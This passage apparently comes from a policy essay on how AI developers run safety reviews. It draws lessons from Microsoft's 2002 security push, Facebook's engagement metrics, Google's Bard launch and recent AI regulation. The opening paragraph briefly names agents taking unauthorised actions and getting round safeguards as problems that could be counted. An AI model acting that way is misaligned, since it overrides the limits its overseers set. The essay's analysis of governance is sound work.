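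Some AI problems can be counted, such as unauthorised actions by agents or successful attempts to get round a safeguard. A common definition would let companies compare themselves over time, but Facebook's experience suggests a danger in relying on such counts. Its managers had a precise score for interaction and a much vaguer idea of harm, so they prioritised interaction. An AI company that counts agents' mistakes but can't measure catastrophic risk may put its effort into reducing the mistakes.

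### Reviews when rivals are moving quickly

Microsoft's reviewers had months for a review. Even on Microsoft's shortest schedule, a Final Security Review of GPT‑6.2 Astra would have started in mid-September 2026, two weeks after GPT‑6 Astra went on sale and before OpenAI had decided not to release GPT‑6.1 Astra. To give reviewers that much time, AI developers would have to release models less often or review them continuously during training, as OpenAI now says it does.

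Microsoft could also delay releases with little risk of losing customers, because Windows ran on more than nine in ten personal computers in 2002 and few of their owners could easily switch. Google was in a similar position with search until ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other, so a release review that survives only while the company is comfortably ahead won't be much use to them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and Google DeepMind's internal councils have stronger formal powers than Microsoft's security team had, but executives can quickly speed up a review they control, as the Bard launch showed.

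### Pressure from outside

Outside enforcement played little part in Gates's decision, and customers had already given Microsoft enough reason to act. The company settled with the Federal Trade Commission over security claims about its Passport sign-in service, and accepted regular outside audits, in August 2002, seven months after the memo.

Legal requirements mattered more where customers gave companies weaker reasons to invest in safety. Haugen's disclosures embarrassed Facebook but didn't force it to change its ranking system. The states' 2026 settlement with Meta did force product changes, and its limits tighten if rivals accept similar terms. No comparable rule applied to chatbots in early 2023, so Google had no assurance that OpenAI or Microsoft would delay their releases if it delayed its own.

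Outside bodies can also disappear. The Cyber Safety Review Board had no power to punish Microsoft, but its criticism helped prompt Nadella's order. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the board's members.

AI developers now face binding rules in California and the EU, which Google's reviewers couldn't rely on in 2023. The rules should help safety staff most with harms to people outside the company's customer base, where staff may have no customer complaints to cite. But although California holds a developer to its own safety framework, the developer can still loosen that framework under pressure from a rival.
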